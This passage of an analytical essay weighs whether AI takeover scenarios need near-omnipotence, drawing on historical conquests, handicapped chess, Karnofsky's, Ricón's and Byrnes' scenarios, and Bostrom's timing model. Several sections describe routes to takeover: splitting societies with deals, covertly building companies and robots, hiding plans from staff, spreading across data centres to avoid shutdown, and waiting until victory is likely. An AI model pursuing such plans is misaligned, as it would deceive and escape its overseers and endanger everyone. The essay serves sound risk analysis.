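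This shows that an AI can reach decision-makers without waiting for their institutions to approve it. It is a good reply on rules and paperwork, which a few officials can change with little loss to themselves. It doesn't help much with the water gangs, because they don't lack advice. Alexander himself doubts in Astral Codex Ten that better forecasts will improve policy. He notes that governments keep many policies that hardly any honest expert supports, and that people on social media keep making claims that an AI on their phones could correct immediately.

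Fukuyama's obstacle is more serious for some goals than for others. A city's water system needs the lasting cooperation of nearly everyone who lives there, while a private laboratory needs only a few hundred employees and a landlord, as long as everyone else leaves it alone.

### Small groups that took over large societies

A few outsiders have sometimes overcome a whole society's resistance. In a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued that three such cases make an AI takeover more plausible. The table lists them and a later one from India.

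| Conquest | Force | Main advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 soldiers at first | Local allies, smallpox, steel, horses |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 men at first | An Inca civil war, horses, steel, the capture of the emperor |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Malacca, 1511 | About 1,200 men | Ships and cannon |
| Robert Clive, Bengal, 1757 | About 3,000, most of them Indian | A secret deal with an enemy commander |

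Cortés needed more than weapons to conquer Mexico. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men, despite their steel and guns. When he besieged the city the next year, he had around 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other peoples who hated Aztec rule. Smallpox had also killed a large part of the city's population, including the emperor. But it killed many of Cortés's allies too, so the alliance probably explains more of his victory than the disease does. He didn't have to persuade his allies to act against their interests, because they wanted the Aztecs defeated as much as he did.

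Weapons mattered more in Peru. Pizarro's men ambushed the emperor Atahualpa among thousands of mostly unarmed attendants and captured him without losing a man. One person gave the empire its orders, so his captivity paralysed it for months. An epidemic, possibly smallpox, had probably killed an earlier emperor and so helped start the civil war that divided the Incas. The last independent Inca state still survived until 1572, forty years after the ambush.

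Albuquerque's case is the best evidence that disease isn't necessary, since Europeans brought no new plague to Asian ports. But the Portuguese took a harbour and its trade, not the country behind it. In Bengal, Clive faced an army of perhaps 50,000, but much of it didn't fight because its commander, Mir Jafar, had agreed to change sides in return for the throne. A group can also seize power without better weapons or a plague. In 1917 the Bolsheviks, a party with a few hundred thousand members in an empire of some 160 million people, took the Russian capital with the help of soldiers stationed there. They then needed years of civil war to control the rest of the country.

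In all these cases a small group used a divided society's own people against it. An AI that was very good at finding such divisions and offering each side a deal might do the same without being anywhere near omnipotent. Yet nobody has shown that the conquerors were more intelligent than the people they defeated. The conquerors had better equipment, and the Spaniards also had experience from earlier conquests in the Caribbean. So the cases fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that power comes from tools and knowledge at least as well as the view that it comes from intelligence.

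The famous conquests are also a selection of successes. In 1520 Spanish officials sent Pánfilo de Narváez to Mexico with a larger force to arrest Cortés, who defeated him and won over most of his soldiers with promises of gold. Eight years later Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, similar weapons and the same hope of riches, and only four of the men survived. The conquests show that a small group can win, but we would need a count of the failures to know how often.

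### Chess without a knight

Chess players can vary skill and resources separately, which historians can't do with events like Cortés's conquest of Mexico. When a computer starts a game without one of its pieces, the result shows how much skill it takes to make up for the missing piece.

In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the chess program Komodo 5–1 in six games that Komodo started without a knight. A rough guess is that Komodo was about 900 rating points stronger than he was, but programs and people rarely play rated games against each other. If that guess is right, the standard rating formula gives Smerdon an expected total of 0.03 points from six games with equal pieces. He instead scored what a player rated 280 points above his opponent would expect to score. The missing knight was therefore worth nearly 1,200 rating points, though six games are too few for a precise estimate.

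Programs have since become much better at playing with a handicap. An ordinary chess program assumes that its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a knight down, it rates every line as lost, so it has little basis for choosing a move that sets a difficult problem. The developers of Leela Chess Zero trained versions that allow for an opponent's mistakes, keep the position complicated and avoid exchanging pieces. Without a knight, these versions have beaten grandmasters in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Without a queen, they beat many club players at that speed, but strong players with more time usually win.

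The gain came from a better understanding of the opponent, and it supports the view that a superintelligence could overcome a large disadvantage against people who decide in a hurry. It also shows that resources can outweigh a great deal of skill when people have time to use them carefully. Help matters even more, since an amateur a knight ahead who copied the moves of an ordinary chess program on a laptop would almost never lose, even to the best version of Leela. In this respect, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the fair comparison is with people who have AI assistance, provided the assistant is on their side.

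We can't use chess to estimate how large a handicap an AI would face in the world, or how many rating points a factory or an army is worth. Chess players also know from the first move that they are opponents, while people might supply an AI with money and equipment for years before noticing a conflict. And chess pieces never change sides, whereas most of the soldiers who took Tenochtitlan with Cortés were local people who joined him after he arrived.

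## Does the danger from AI depend on near-omnipotence?

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe differ widely in how powerful the AI must be. The table orders five kinds of argument, starting with the one that requires the most power.

| Catastrophe | What the AI must be able to do | What people still do for it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover within weeks, with no visible preparation | Invent and build a fast, cheap replacement for human industry, such as tiny self-copying machines | Fill a few laboratory orders |
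| Takeover after a sudden leap in ability | Learn any field much faster than experts, recruit helpers, and later rebuild industry from scrap | Leave chips, solar panels and robots lying around |
| Takeover after years of hidden preparation | Match skilled people, but think faster and plan better | Build most of the factories |
| Takeover by numbers | Match skilled people, in hundreds of millions of copies that act together | Supply the chips and employ the AIs |
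| Gradual loss of control | Do most jobs well enough that people hand them over | Nearly everything, until they can't take it back |

Only a takeover with no visible preparation comes close to needing the omnipotence assumption. If nobody can build nanotechnology quickly, the best-known shortcut to such a takeover is unavailable. The other AI danger scenarios have different weak points.

### Hundreds of millions of AIs

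In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), Karnofsky sets aside the question of why AIs would attack humanity. He asks what would happen if they did, with no more ability than a skilled person working from a computer. His answer relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. In his example, developers in about 2036 use 10³⁰ operations to train the first such system, and each copy then needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the same amount of computing could run

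10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 310 million

copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers.

In an appendix to Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), the blogger José Luis Ricón objects that this calculation ignores memory. GPT-3 took up 350 gigabytes, and the 1,024 chips that reportedly trained it had at most 32 gigabytes each. Together, the chips could hold only about 90 copies at once, whereas a count based on computing speed gives 125,000.

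But one loaded copy can work on many tasks at once, so 90 copies could do the work of far more than 90 agents. Epoch AI's *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (2026) starts from the supply of memory and still gets 33 to 171 million agents running the best models, or billions running efficient open ones. This estimate includes chips from every owner, while Karnofsky considered a single developer. Even so, his number looks reasonable, and the world may get close to it years before 2036.

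Having many AI agents isn't enough if they lack important skills. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated about 7 million, but warned that people could still do many tasks that AI couldn't do with any amount of computing. But once AI can do a job, the number of AIs doing it could rise very fast. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

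Karnofsky's most demanding premise is that the AIs would act together, including those people relied on to stop the others. If half of them stayed loyal to humans, humanity would have as many AIs as its opponents, plus its existing factories and armies. Whether the AIs would act together depends on what they want, so evidence about their abilities isn't enough to predict it.

The AIs would also need somewhere to run where nobody could switch them off. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could own the property on the AIs' behalf, and he expects companies and armies to put AIs in charge of robots and drones anyway. The AIs in his scenario therefore need a lot of human help, but mostly help that people already sell.

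### A fast planner with ordinary technology

Ricón thinks a single system could, given enough time, threaten humanity's existence even with limited abilities. In the main part of his essay, he assumes that nobody will build nanotechnology better than living cells, that the AI can't improve itself much, and that it is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. It still thinks very fast, remembers all public data and makes plans too complicated for people. He compares it to Google's entire staff, if they could share thoughts, never forgot anything and worked a hundred times faster.

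An AI could start by making or stealing money online. It could then set up a company, hire people who never meet the founder, and develop robots to run its factories. None of this requires new science, but building and testing the robots would be slow. Ricón concedes that without nanotechnology an AI would need human cooperation or many general-purpose robots, and he doubts that it could develop good robots without trial and error and experts on site. He also points out that a data centre dropped into the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest.

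The AI would also have to keep its plan secret and complete every step without anyone stopping it, although human criminals have managed many of the steps individually. Ricón mentions that employees might become suspicious if so few of them seemed to accomplish so much. A large model also needs powerful computers, so an escaped AI would have few places to hide if the big data centres were secure. One of his reviewers answered that an AI might spread itself out. In one simulation, training a model across eight cities on three continents was at most about 3.5 times slower than usual.

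Ricón assumes that safety research has failed and that somebody has given the AI a harmful goal. His essay is therefore good evidence that a dangerous AI wouldn't need science-fiction technology, but it isn't evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Could an AI do without people?

Killing everyone would take more than defeating them. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes his team's attempt to work out how an AI might do it. They concluded that it would need to aim for human extinction, control key physical systems, get people to help while hiding its plans, and survive without human support.

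Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that "there's no hurry", because an AI that had taken permanent control would have billions of years to wipe out humanity. This is a fair answer to the objection that a slow extinction plan must fail, but it assumes the AI already has that control. An AI that still needs people to run its power stations may find it hard to take control or keep it.

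The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this dependence would end almost immediately. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a new kind of AI, which learns as the human brain does, will overtake today's language models. He guesses that it could match a person while running on one gaming graphics card. Developers might then need no more than 30 person-years of work to turn a version that seemed irrelevant into a superintelligence. That could take two years or less than a week. He doesn't assume the superintelligence would be omniscient. If it had never come across cryptocurrency, it would have to read about it, but he expects that after a day it would understand the subject better than any expert.

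The brain proves that such an efficient learner is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that one will appear so suddenly. Byrnes also predicted that language models would never become more than a useful research tool. To explain why a simple method might stay undiscovered, he cited the Riemann hypothesis, which had remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. AI has since produced a proof, and language models have settled several other famous conjectures. If they keep improving, a new kind of AI would arrive in a world with much more experience of powerful AI than Byrnes expects.

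In a comment on the post, one reader argued that many predictions of doom depend on an unstated assumption about logistics. Wars and factories need long supply lines. The reader thought that even if some technology could replace those supply lines, an AI would need a year or more of experiments to develop it.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth suddenly died, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on a chip attached to a solar panel and controls two robots. It could collect chips and panels from empty buildings, build more robots from scrap, and take as long as it liked to learn to make new chips. Byrnes suggested drawing the circuits with electron beams, which is very slow but needs much simpler machines than extreme ultraviolet light does.

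The reader objected that the power grid would fail within days. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel for that reason, and the reader agreed that the AI could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully.

A rough calculation supports Byrnes on this point. If each pair of robots took a year to build another pair, two robots would become a million in 19 years. Even if one chip in twenty failed every year, more than a fifth would still work after 30 years. The plan is most fragile at the start, because an AI whose only two robots broke in the first month would be stuck. A careful AI would want thousands of robots before it risked losing the people who maintain everything else, and the easiest way to get those robots would be to let people build them.

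### Time to notice

An AI that needs human supply chains has to wait, make deals, or build its own equipment where somebody might see it. How much this helps people depends on how well they monitor for such activity. If outsiders have the same chance of discovering the preparations every month, they are more likely to discover them the longer the preparations take.

| Length of preparations | Chance of staying hidden if the monthly risk of discovery is 10% | If it is 1% |
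|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90% | 99% |
| 2 years | 8% | 79% |
| 5 years | 0.2% | 55% |

Good inspectors would almost certainly catch a five-year plan, but poor ones would probably miss it. In reality, the chances of detection in different months wouldn't be independent, since a disguise that works in January will probably work in February too.

The reader who raised logistics thought this time was very valuable. An AI that can run only in its developer's data centre has to take over that data centre instead of escaping, and the developer's staff can watch it there. They could also use the extra months to do safety research with AI's help. Byrnes considers such help close to hopeless, because he thinks any AI of his new kind that was good enough to contribute could easily invent superintelligence.

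People might also see everything the AI was doing and not object. Another participant argued that an AI that needed mines and factories would need human approval, and could get it by promising wealth to the powerful and profits to companies. Epoch AI expects almost unlimited demand for a robot that can replace a worker at a fraction of the cost. If humanoid robot production kept doubling every six months, it would pass ten million a year by about 2030. An AI that planned to use such robots against people wouldn't have to hide them, because people would be buying them.

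Good behaviour by the AIs in the meantime would not be very reassuring. Karnofsky compares them to people who want a revolution, most of whom don't attack until they have a realistic chance of winning. A slower path to danger gives people more opportunities to keep control of factories, weapons and power supplies, but they could still gradually hand over that control because each step is profitable.

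### Cures, the climate and the case for hurrying

The promised benefits of superintelligence also depend on prerequisites. These promises matter because people use them to argue for building it sooner. Bostrom (2026) makes the most careful version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

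In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

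In the model, death rates fall on the day of the launch, with no time for experiments, trials or manufacturing. This assumption alone makes surprisingly little difference. If the treatments took 20 years to arrive, the limit would still be about 95%, because the people who lived to receive them would gain so much.

The limit depends much more on what would happen without a superintelligence. One reader called the paper's framing a false choice between a superintelligence that can immediately solve almost anything and a world that never becomes more capable. People could also use weaker AI to improve medicine. Bostrom expects such systems to reduce deaths only slowly, because new treatments must go through trials and then reach the whole world. But a superintelligence's treatments would need trials and factories too. If those take up most of the time, weaker AI might reduce deaths almost as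 quickly.

Suppose a superintelligence launched today would deliver the treatments in 20 years, and people with safer AI would take 30. At Bostrom's death rates, a successful launch would give people an average of 865 more years, and waiting would give them 682. The launch would then increase life expectancy only if the risk were below 21%. Nobody knows the real dates, and the gap could be far longer than ten years, but the case for accepting a very high risk depends on how long the gap is.

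Bostrom accepts that another source of life extension could justify a considerable delay. If people expected ageing to slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch. DaystarEld, a commenter on the paper, fairly objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely such life extension is, although he models progress in safety in great detail. Bostrom did test what would happen if death rates fell to his post-launch level before the launch. The best pause became longer, but not dramatically so, partly because he discounted future years by 3% a year. At 1.5%, some pauses were much longer.

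Some readers accept the medical premise of Bostrom's paper without argument. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a sympathetic commentary, notes the assumption that a superintelligence with the right goals "could deliver biological immortality quickly" and counts it among the "true facts". Critics have focused on the paper's conclusion. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom himself advises moving quickly towards the ability to build superintelligence, then perhaps pausing briefly before using it fully. He adds that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and he warns in his preface to the forum version that it leaves out other important factors.

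Repairing the climate would depend even more on industry. The air contains about 1.1 trillion tonnes more carbon dioxide than it did before the industrial age. No machine could separate a tonne of it from air using less than 0.44 billion joules, so removing this excess would take at least about 5 × 10²⁰ joules, nearly as much energy as humanity uses in a year. Today's machines need more than ten times the minimum, and the oceans would release more carbon dioxide as the level in the air fell. A superintelligence could design better machines, but someone would have to build and power them on an enormous scale. Reflecting some sunlight back into space could cool the planet within a year or two at much lower cost, but it would leave the carbon dioxide in place, and governments might never agree to it.

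The benefits people hope for from AI, like the dangers they fear, don't depend on omnipotence. About 62 million people die each year. A treatment that prevented a tenth of those deaths would save about six million lives if AI made it available just one year earlier.

### One scenario among several

People who find rapid nanotechnology absurd often dismiss the whole danger from AI. Ricón wrote his essay partly for them, since he thinks most people would rather keep believing the risk is fake than read Drexler's *Nanosystems* to find out. Proof that self-copying machines would take 50 years to develop would remove most of the case for a takeover with no visible preparation, but it would not affect Karnofsky's argument, because his AIs use ordinary computers and weapons.

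Planning only for the most extreme scenario is just as risky. Ricón points out that if an AI will always find a way to win, there is little reason to study how it might do so. Byrnes expects superintelligence to need very little computing, so he considers it only marginally useful for governments to know where the large data centres are. But a government that acted on that view would be badly prepared if dangerous AI turned out to need those data centres for another ten years. Wulfsohn's experience with the "god scenario" suggests that people can make this mistake even when they consider the extreme case unlikely.

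Ricón wants more work on making society harder to attack, through better computer security, protection against disease, and cooperation between the owners of large data centres. One of his reviewers compared this to building taller highway barriers to deal with dangerous self-driving cars, when making the cars safe would be cheaper. Ricón agreed that safe systems would be preferable, but answered that some people will build or use AI with bad intentions whatever careful developers do. Some of these defences would also be useful anyway, since making a data centre harder for an AI to escape also helps keep thieves out.
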